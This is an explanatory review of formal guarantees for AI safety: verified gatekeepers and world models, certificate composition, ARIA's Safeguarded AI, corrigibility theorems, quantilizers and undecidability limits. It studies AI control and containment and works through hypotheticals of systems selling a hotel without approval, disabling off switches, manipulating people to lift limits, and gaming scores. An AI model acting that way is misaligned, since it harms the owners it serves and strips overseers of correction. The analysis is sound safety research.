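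They say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level for one component can't make up for a low level for another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model is rigorous, but it is about a simulator that nobody understands. Only level 7 of the specification scale covers human values in full, which is close to what Gabriel calls maximalist alignment. A system can have a strong guarantee with a level 3 specification, which might cover only collisions or passwords.

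### What the certificate leaves out

A low proved failure rate rules out harm only if the model is right and the specification covers the harms that matter. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

total risk ≤ proved failure rate + chance that the model is wrong + chance that the specification misses a harm

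Suppose the verifier proves that the river will overtop the wall with a probability of at most 0.000001 a year. The model omits landslides into the reservoir, and the engineers estimate the chance of this or any similar error at 0.01. A sudden release could also sweep away people fishing from the bank even if the river stays below the wall, and the specification does not cover this harm. The engineers estimate the chance of this or any other missed harm at 0.02. The three probabilities add up to 0.030001, or about 3%.

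A stronger proof would add little safety here. Reducing the proved failure rate to zero would lower the total by one in a million, while halving the chance of a wrong model would lower it by 5,000 times as much. The true risk may be well below 3%, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a flood. But the 0.01 and 0.02 are judgements that the verifier can't check.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend building doubts about the model into the model, so that the guarantee reflects them. If the engineers did this with their 1% doubt, the certified failure rate might rise from one in a million to about 1%, which would be more accurate but wouldn't make the dam any safer.

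Errors in the model also accumulate over time. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of only

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step lasts one minute and ε is one in 10,000, this probability is 99.4% after an hour, 87% after a day and 36% after a week. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving outputs for a limited period, after which the system must be approved again or shut down safely. Limiting the period makes each proof easier, but it lowers the risk over a year only if the monitor or the staff notice errors in the model between approvals.

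### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to machines in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing or about what would happen if a transistor was defective. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of the risk.

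Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but says that the model needs to be sound, not exact. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. A model that uses such limits can also start from rough measurements. This answers Dickson's worry that a proof would need impossibly detailed data, such as a complete map of a human brain.

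Her answer works well where engineers know a safe limit, as they might for rainfall above the dam. Synthetic DNA is a harder test. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verified system could check whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence is below a cautious limit. Dickson says predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone would require simulating a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

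Ammann replies that, without predicting the illness, it would be enough to compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The calculation is far easier than Dickson's, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions someone inserting a sequence directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, which a test for viral entry wouldn't detect.

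Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, has a more modest plan. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and engineers would prove only that the synthesis machine can't make any others. This is much more feasible because the proof doesn't have to establish which sequences are safe.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, as Kosoy's regret bounds do. But writing down a false assumption makes it less dangerous only if critics find the mistake in time.

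They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do. Humans may also be unable to understand or check the attacker's model.

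### Whether anyone can specify harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, the utility people would normally expect. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose that opening the dam's gates floods a farmer's field and leaves him with a utility of 0.4. If his default is 0.7 and an earlier release would have left him with 0.8, the system has harmed him. If someone sets his default at 0.3 because his farm is on a flood plain, the same flood doesn't count as harm. The definition is precise, but it depends on the default, and choosing that is the hard moral question.

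Shah's warning about optimising for a slightly wrong definition applies to safety specifications too. Someone operating the gates by hand would probably avoid a sudden release when people were fishing, even if no rule mentioned them. A system optimising the schedule for profit might choose that release.

Dickson doubts that anyone could specify some harms at all. For example, a genuine photograph can be misinformation in the wrong context, so a proof that a chatbot never misinforms would have to cover every way people might use its answers. Ammann largely concedes this. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, where people can specify which states to avoid without writing down all their preferences. She also says it isn't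 meant to solve "ambitious alignment", which means giving a highly advanced AI system the right goals.

Hatfield-Dodds complained in a comment on Ammann's post that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann does say the approach is meant for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that a system won't exploit it. Ammann doesn't answer this in her post, beyond limiting how much information each output can carry. The dam's operators would presumably talk to the system, and the proof about the river wouldn't protect them from manipulation.

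### Whether proofs can reach this scale

In his talk, Hatfield-Dodds says that formal tools can't usefully verify even a small language model with a few billion parameters. Ammann agrees, but says that the verifier she and her co-authors propose checks the system's outputs against the world model and doesn't have to analyse the system's parameters.

Checking outputs has limits too. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. Omohundro answered a similar objection in the comments on Dickson's post, saying that engineers don't need to verify software in general because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. The verifier can also reject some safe outputs, as long as it accepts enough useful ones.

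Formal proofs have taken a lot of skilled labour, and advocates expect AI to do most of it. Ammann notes that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects much less help with models and specifications. If he is right, AI will mainly lower the proved failure rate, which was already the smallest part of the risk at the dam. Ammann hopes that AI will help with the rest too, for instance by finding surprising cases that a specification allows. She wants human experts to audit the models, so the experts' time might become the new bottleneck.

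Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware" in his comment, and said that monitoring would be pointless if people had a guarantee. The second complaint is unfair, because a guarantee that rests on assumptions is a good reason to monitor those assumptions, just as engineers still inspect the piers of a bridge that has a load rating.

Even a sound proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that a customer can't easily tell whether a device's circuits match the design in the proof, or which system is at the other end of an internet connection. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication on trusted hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a similar system, in which secure hardware signs a statement that a particular safety filter ran before an answer appeared. They warn that a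 malicious developer could still trick the filter, so the signature doesn't show that the filter worked.

### Certificates that don't combine

Ammann accepts that each application may be narrow, but hopes that many together could cover a wide range of uses. This is harder because certificates that are valid separately may not remain valid in combination. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, prove that certificates can fail in this way when an AI system acts on a record it receives from a software tool.

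In their example, the system proposes to approve a transaction. The record shows a risk score of 0.46 from a credit check, which has a limit of 0.60. The record could be wrong in two ways. The true score might be up to 0.10 higher, and the score might have come from a sanctions screen, which has a limit of 0.52.

| Error | Highest possible score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Safe |
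| Source only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Safe |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Unsafe |

One certificate could correctly state that the transaction is safe despite any error in the score, and another that it is safe despite an error in the source, but the transaction is unsafe if both errors occur. With these limits, the same is true of every recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50.

The theorem is about two kinds of error in one record, but larger certificates can leave the same gap. Suppose one team proves that the dam is safe in the worst storm if its motors have power, and another proves that it is safe without power in ordinary rain. Neither proof covers a storm that cuts off the power.

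Delattre and colleagues solve the problem by checking the errors together, testing the worst possible score for each possible source. This is easy with two sources, but ten components, each either working or broken, have 1,024 combinations.

Certificates can combine more cheaply if each one states how much error it passes on. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, considers a series of stages in which stage i tolerates an error of up to mᵢ and multiplies any error by at most gᵢ. The whole series then tolerates an initial error of up to

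B = the smallest value of mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁)

Suppose three stages in a series tolerate errors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first two multiply errors by 2 and 3. The initial error can then be at most 0.5 for the first stage, 0.3 for the second (0.6 ÷ 2) and 0.1 for the third (0.6 ÷ 6). The series therefore tolerates an initial error of 0.1, much less than any stage tolerates by itself.

### ARIA's change of course

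Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal vaporware. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would test it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, had set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

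In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every applicant anyway.

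By May 2026, Ammann was directing the programme and had written a new plan for it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely". ARIA has moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into open-source tools that help AI systems and people write and check models, specifications and proofs. The programme ends in 2027 and will apply the tools to cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

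One of these reasons is about how fast AI is improving and the other is about politics, so neither counts against the proofs themselves. But the original idea, a powerful AI system doing valuable work in the physical world through a gatekeeper, still has to be demonstrated. The new plan includes controllers with monitors and backups as a later possibility. It also predicts that as proofs become easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which are the two largest parts of the risk at the dam.

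### What people have verified so far

The best precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers installed formally verified software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, in real vehicles. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. This is good evidence that proofs can protect software against intelligent opponents. However, the specifications described how a computer should behave, which engineers can write down completely enough to be useful.

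Other researchers have verified software that surrounds a language model. Koomullil wrote 22 types of certificate in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. One type shows that an AI system's proposed action meets stated conditions before it goes ahead. Koomullil doesn't attempt to prove that the system's answers are correct about the world. In a test on a computer's file system, this method blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 28%. The proofs were valid, but the other 33% got through because the stated conditions didn't cover them. Ordinary use may contain fewer unsafe actions than this test, but the result suggests that 0.02 could be too low a figure for missed harms.

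*Containment Verification* (2026) proves that a software boundary enforces its policy whatever the AI system tries to do, as long as all the system's effects on the outside world pass through the boundary. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) proves that a safety gate refuses requests when part of it fails.

These proofs show that a program follows its design or that an action meets a written rule. They don't address human values, so people have to decide separately whether the rule is a good one. Ammann's plan lists as open problems how to find out which risks the people affected would accept and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

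## Guarantees of a narrower property than alignment

Engineers could specify the software in DARPA's vehicles completely enough to verify it, and some researchers want to do something similar with AI systems. They try to guarantee a property much narrower than alignment with human values. The property might be that people can always switch the system off, or that the system rarely does anything a sensible person wouldn't do.

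### Safety through rationality

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, argue that humanity needs safety guarantees and that alignment isn't the best way to get them. Their main objection is that alignment has no well-defined target. People disagree about morality within and between societies, and harmonising their ethical systems would take decades, if not centuries. Even an agreed list of human values might suit AI systems badly. For example, strong laws against murder make less sense for systems that can be copied or restarted than for beings who die once.

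Kornai and colleagues also reject the assumption behind Wiener's warning, that people should put their own purposes into machines. They think treating a highly intelligent system as a slave is wrong, and also unsafe because a system that keeps improving gets better at escaping constraints imposed by others. They want a safeguard that grows stronger as the system improves, so they base it on the system's ability to reason.

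The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that any agent who acts for purposes and reasons consistently must accept what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. It tells agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. In outline, his argument is:

1. An agent who acts for a purpose must regard it as worth pursuing.
2. She needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all, so she must value them.
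3. She must therefore claim a right to them.
4. Her only ground for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes, so she must grant the same right to every other such agent.

If this is correct, a system that rejected the principle would contradict itself, and making it more rational would make it safer. Kornai and colleagues call this a "safety dividend".

Other researchers formalised the argument in 2019 and checked it with a theorem prover. This shows that it is valid, but not that its premises are true. Many philosophers reject the third step, because needing something doesn't commit anyone to claiming a right to it. For example, a chess player needs her king but doesn't think her opponent has a duty to spare it.

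The proposal also assumes that a system will act on what it can prove. Kornai and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a person who knows she shouldn't eat a slice of cheesecake but is tempted anyway. They expect advanced systems to combine a theorem prover with trained networks that supply something like drives, but leave open which part should control the other. They also assume that competition will favour systems that are rational in Gewirth's sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence is compatible with any final goal, implies that a system could become very good at achieving its goals without ever giving weight to anyone's rights.

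For now, Kornai and colleagues propose to develop such systems in a sandbox where the only tool is a theorem prover and the only output is a verified proof. The systems would work through increasingly hard tasks, from simplifying formulas to moral reasoning. They say that much of this is still a research plan. The sandbox provides the closest thing to a guarantee in the plan, since a system that can only output proofs can't manufacture paperclips, but it doesn't show how the system would behave outside.

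Moral disagreement also returns at the last stage. When principles conflict, as they do over abortion, Kornai and colleagues expect only proofs relative to some ranking of the principles, which someone has to supply. Gewirth's principle is itself a moral value, and building a system to follow it looks a lot like what Gabriel calls minimalist alignment.

### The cost of agreeing on many values

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) tries to calculate how hard it would be to agree on many values. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have M objectives, each of which scores every possible state of a task from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of each score are within ε of each other. In the basic version, the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing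 power, so Nayebi argues that anything slow in this model will be slower in practice.

He proves a lower bound on communication that grows in proportion to

M N² log(1/ε)

The reasoning is that two agents need about log₂(1/ε) bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other, and that each of the roughly N²/2 pairs of agents must do this for each of M objectives. With 1,000 agents, 1,000 objectives and ε at 1%, this comes to about 3.3 billion bits, or roughly 400 megabytes. Many film files are larger than that, so the bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of agents or objectives is enormous.

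The N² also looks too high, because one message can serve many pairs of agents. In the proof's example, each agent knows one number, and all of them have to agree on the sum. A coordinator could collect the numbers and announce the total, with communication growing roughly in proportion to N. More agents and more objectives would still require more communication, but the increase would be less steep than Nayebi claims.

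His more alarming figures come from an upper bound on how long his own procedure takes. The bound grows with the number of states a task can be in, and a task that involves 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. The procedure becomes exponentially slower still if the agents have limited computing power and noisy messages. But the bound doesn't rule out a faster procedure. His practical advice, to settle on a small set of values, is sensible anyway, since each extra objective adds work.

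### Provable corrigibility

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a set of values meant to make a system corrigible in the sense Soares and colleagues defined in 2015. A corrigible system shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from asking, doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown, and builds only successors that also accept shutdown. Otherwise, it carries out its task.

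The basic model is a version of the off-switch game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or shut itself down, and can also send the human messages. Nayebi gives the assistant five objectives, multiplies its score on each by a weight, and adds the results. The weights below are invented, but they satisfy his conditions if the mildest breach of caution scores −0.5.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
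|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or shutting down | 100 |
| Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise as low as −1 | 70 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything it tells the human is true, otherwise −1 | 60 |
| Caution | 0 if its action leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, otherwise as low as −1 | 50 |
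| The task | From −10 to 10, according to how useful the result is | 1 |

If the assistant acts without approval, its deference score falls from 1 to −1, and it loses 200 points. Acting could gain it at most 190 points: 120 from truthfulness, 50 from caution, 20 from the task, and none from the switch, which waiting doesn't affect. The assistant therefore waits, however useful acting would be. Nayebi proves that in one round an assistant that maximises this total always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible side effects, and only then considers the task.

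A guarantee of corrigibility would have saved the hotel, because the system would have had to ask the owner to approve the sale, and she would have refused. The system wouldn't have needed to understand her wishes any better, and this is the main attraction of guaranteeing corrigibility instead of alignment.

### What the corrigibility theorems require

Real systems would have to learn these scores, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. In the example, the assistant has a margin of 10 points in favour of waiting, 50 in favour of telling the truth and 5 in favour of caution. The probability that it breaches any of the three is at most

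(1/10 + 1/50 + 1/5) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

If both errors are 0.01 points, this is 1.6%. But the scoring error here is the largest error in any possible situation, whereas Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, an average that can be small even when the error in a rare situation is large. He describes the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, such as checking the assistant's statements against retrieved documents, and says that current signals for honesty and caution work over the length of a chat but not yet for agents that work for hours.

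Nayebi's theorem for several rounds is much weaker. It discounts each later round by another factor of γ and requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score. The margin for caution is always smaller than caution's own weight, while his other conditions make the sum more than four and a half times that weight. These conditions can all hold only if γ is below 0.1, so each round must count less than a tenth as much to the assistant as the one before. He suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but larger weights also increase the sum.

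The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.05, it is at least 21 times as large for two rounds as for one, and at least 421 times as large for three. Another result limits the chance that humans gradually lose control, but over ten rounds it allows a 99% chance that they lose half of their control. As they stand, these theorems guarantee very little about an assistant that works all day.

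Nayebi proves separately that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. A corrigible assistant can do harm on average if the human approves bad proposals, and an assistant that disables its off switch might do only good. To get from corrigibility to benefit, he assumes the human is vigilant, meaning that she stops the assistant whenever she would expect its action to be worse than shutdown, given what she knows. He also assumes that shutting down isn't harmful on average, which might be false for a system that runs a dam or a ventilator.

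An attacker might also overwrite the five objectives. Nayebi proves that no procedure can check every altered system for all time, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits how strange a system's actions can be without requiring anyone to approve them. It needs a base distribution, a trusted source of possible actions, such as what people would do in the same situation. The system ranks these actions by its own estimate of how good they are, then picks one at random from the best fraction, q. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser, which always takes the action it ranks highest.

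Suppose an action a has probability D(a) in the base distribution. If it is in the best fraction q, the quantilizer picks it with probability D(a)/q, and otherwise never picks it. (An action on the borderline gets somewhere in between.) So its probability under the quantilizer, Q(a), satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

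expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution)/q

Suppose the base distribution is what competent hotel managers do when an owner asks them to stop losses, and one in 100,000 would sell the hotel without asking her. If such a sale counts as a harm of 1 and nothing else counts as harm, the expected harm of the base distribution is 0.00001. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001, so the probability that it sells the hotel is at most 1 in 1,000, whereas a maximiser that ranked the sale highest would always sell.

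The guarantee holds even if nobody specifies the harm and however wrong the system's ranking is. That is a big advantage over proofs that need a world model and a safety specification. Taylor also proved that no other method can get a higher expected score under the same cap on how much more likely any action becomes. If a method gives one action more than 1/q times its base probability, all the hidden harm might be in that action. If it chooses an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, there is no limit on the harm.

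However, people have to know that the base distribution is safe. By the zero-failure formula, hotel managers would have to make about 300,000 decisions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the base failure rate is below one in 100,000. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the quantilizer's limit rises to one in ten.

The proof also depends on harm never being negative. If ordinary actions have benefits that the system's score leaves out, those benefits could offset serious harms among the highest-ranked actions, and the base distribution would look harmless on average even though its top 1% was terrible. Carey shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), he argues that fully general, autonomous tasks fall into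 this category because their effects could be astronomically good or bad. He leaves open whether any important task meets Taylor's assumptions.

### The price in performance

A smaller q gives higher-scoring actions but a weaker limit on harm. Suppose the base distribution's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and its average hidden harm is 0.02 points.

| q | Average score | Limit on average harm | Guaranteed average value |
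|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 49.98 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.2 | 94.8 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 20 | 79.95 |

The guarantee here is best at q = 0.02. Beyond that point, the extra harm the system might do outweighs the small gain in score.

A quantilizer loses more performance when the best ideas are rare, because the limit on how often it can choose a disastrous action applies equally to a brilliant one. If one manager in a million would think of a brilliant plan to save the hotel, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 picks that plan at most once in 10,000 attempts.

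Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated score differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the real aim in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theorem applied. This may be partly because the trained systems only approximated a true quantilizer.

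Developers of language models often use a similar method called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. The expected harm is at most N times that of a single answer, because the returned answer can't be more harmful than all N combined. Even with a learned safety check, the chosen answer can pass the check but break the real safety constraint. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls this safety hacking. If one answer in a million does this, returning the best of 100 could raise the rate to one in 10,000.

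### Repeated choices

MIRI acknowledges in its announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the problem is that the limits add up, so a limit of 0.001 for each decision becomes a limit of 1 after 1,000 decisions, which guarantees nothing in the hotel example.

The guarantee weakens if harm requires a series of unusual steps. Suppose a manager could ruin the hotel only by taking three particular steps in a row, each with a base probability of one in 1,000, so that the base probability of all three is one in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q at 0.01 can make each one 100 times as likely, which raises the probability of all three to as much as one in 1,000. Over n steps, the factor of 1/q becomes (1/q)ⁿ.

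The system could instead choose a whole year's plan at once, which keeps the factor at 1/q. But then it can only pick from the best 1% of complete plans that managers would follow, and can't combine the best decisions of many managers. Kosoy extended the method to sequences of decisions in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* and showed that a computer can find the resulting policy efficiently, under the assumption that the hidden harms of different steps are independent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also derives regret bounds for quantilizers that act over many steps, but the strength of these bounds depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, the bound may be much weaker if the system has to keep moving between states to earn its reward.

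### Whether a narrow guarantee is worth having

Guarantees like these leave the question of values open, as critics often object, and Nayebi has proved this for corrigibility. A corrigible assistant that works for a thief will wait for the thief's approval, and a quantilizer based on careless managers may be up to 1/q times as harmful as they are. It would be misleading to call either system aligned with human values because of its guarantee. "Corrigible" is a better word for what Nayebi's theorem covers, because it makes clear that the buyer still has to supply the judgement.

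The usual reply is that a narrow guarantee gives people the chance to correct their mistakes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes corrigibility as an extra safety layer for systems that learn, an emergency stop that people can use if a system's behaviour starts to diverge catastrophically from human values. Suppose one in ten of the hotel system's proposals would be a serious mistake. If the owner catches 19 out of 20 of these mistakes, only one proposal in 200 does damage. A quantilizer helps less directly, by making the system unlikely to do something irreversible before anyone notices a problem.

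The value of this chance depends on the person making the corrections. If the owner gets used to approving proposals and catches only one bad one in 20, nearly one proposal in ten does damage, even though the system is still perfectly corrigible. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* also warns that a learning system may have an incentive to manipulate people into removing the barriers that limit its score. Nayebi's truthfulness objective rules out lies, but the system could still tell the owner only the facts that favour a sale.

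Even so, the reply is a good one when people can see mistakes coming and have time to stop them. The owner can recognise a contract to sell her hotel even if she can't write down everything she values about it.

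## What cannot be guaranteed

Corrigibility and other narrow guarantees would matter less if people could guarantee alignment itself. Several researchers claim to have proved that nobody can. They draw on computability theory, which covers what any computer could work out given unlimited time, and complexity theory, which covers how long the work would take. The classic results in these fields are beyond dispute, but many recent papers that apply them to alignment are unrefereed preprints, and some of their strongest conclusions don't follow from their theorems.

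### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary then runs for ever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. When given its own text, Contrary would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so the procedure can't exist.

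Now suppose someone claims to have a procedure that can check whether any program is aligned. To keep the specification simple, say that the controller of the dam above the village is aligned if it never opens the gates more than 60%. Take any program Q, and build a controller that works like this:

1. Set the gates to 40%.
2. Run one step of Q.
3. If Q has stopped, open the gates fully. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

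This controller is aligned if and only if Q never stops. A procedure that could check whether any given controller is aligned would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

The mathematician Henry Rice proved a general version of the halting problem result in 1953. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which anyone can check. The theorem also applies only to precisely defined properties. Even with a device that solved the halting problem, nobody could check a program's alignment with human values until somebody had specified those values.

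Alfonseca and colleagues applied computability theory to containment in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) summarises their result as showing that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. The reduction above shows why. A program that runs Q and then does something harmful is harmful if and only if Q halts, so a guard that released every harmless program and blocked every harmful one would solve the halting problem.

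But a guard, like the gatekeeper at the dam, can block anything it can't show to be safe, including the controller built around Q. The theorem therefore limits how much useful work people can get from a contained system, but it doesn't show that harm is unavoidable.

### Checking every system and checking one

Suppose the dam's controller is a table of 200 river levels with a gate setting for each. An engineer can read down the table and verify in ten minutes that no setting is above 60%. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because she needs to check only this system, not every possible one.

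A colleague then adds a line of code that makes the controller, when idle, search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. If it finds one, it opens the gates fully. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. To certify the new controller, the engineer would have to prove the conjecture. She probably can't, but she can avoid needing the proof by deleting the line.

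Undecidability is a problem for a verifier that must be right about every program, including programs designed to defeat it. Developers, as Omohundro pointed out, can design their own programs to be verifiable. A large neural network may be more like the second controller than the first, because training produced it and nobody knows which part to delete. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from how people make neural networks, not from Rice's theorem.

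### Finite machines

Undecidability also requires unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this idea to AI. A feed-forward network always halts because signals pass once through a fixed number of layers. Its alignment is therefore decidable, though checking it may take far too long.

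A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Even systems with few parts can meet this condition. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes a network with layers only four units wide that can simulate any computer if its output is repeatedly fed back in. But the construction encodes the simulated computer's state in the digits of the network's inputs, so it needs numbers with unlimited digits, and a real chip stores only a few digits of each number. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) acknowledges that today's language models aren't Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires, because they have fixed context windows and limited precision.

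Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps with only one system at a time. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no procedure can decide, for every requirement, whether it holds in all finite structures. He concludes from this that no general method can certify safety across all possible hardware. But he accepts that an exhaustive search could, in principle, certify any single finite system. That is usually what an operator wants, since the dam has only one computer to certify.

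A larger problem is that an exhaustive search may take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ (more than 10⁹⁰) patterns of activity. Within one pattern the network is linear and easy to check, but there may be far too many patterns to check them all.

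In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can do this quickly for every network. Großmann cites a proof that the problem is much harder for an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The refereed paper *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) gives an NP-hard lower bound for AI systems that check their own understanding of their instructions.

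These are all worst-case results. Model checking, in which software tests whether a design meets a logical specification, is in general at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, yet engineers have used it on computer chips for decades. Großmann also accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

In a preprint, Agarwal combines these limits into a trilemma. A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no verifier can have all three properties, but that one can have any two.

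| Property given up | Example of a verifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | An exact solver that works through a network's patterns of activity | It may take exponentially long |
| Completeness | A program that calculates cautious limits on a network's outputs | It fails to approve some good systems |
| Soundness | A benchmark with a pass mark | It approves some bad systems |

Agarwal bases the trilemma on two theorems. The first combines results from Katz and colleagues and from Rice to show that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. It is NP-hard to verify feed-forward networks, and impossible to verify every Turing-complete system.

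The second theorem concerns finite observation. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 if its input is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. If a tester tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 will give identical answers, although only the first is aligned. A sound verifier would have to reject both, so it wouldn't be complete. Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, and that this would be true even if P = NP.

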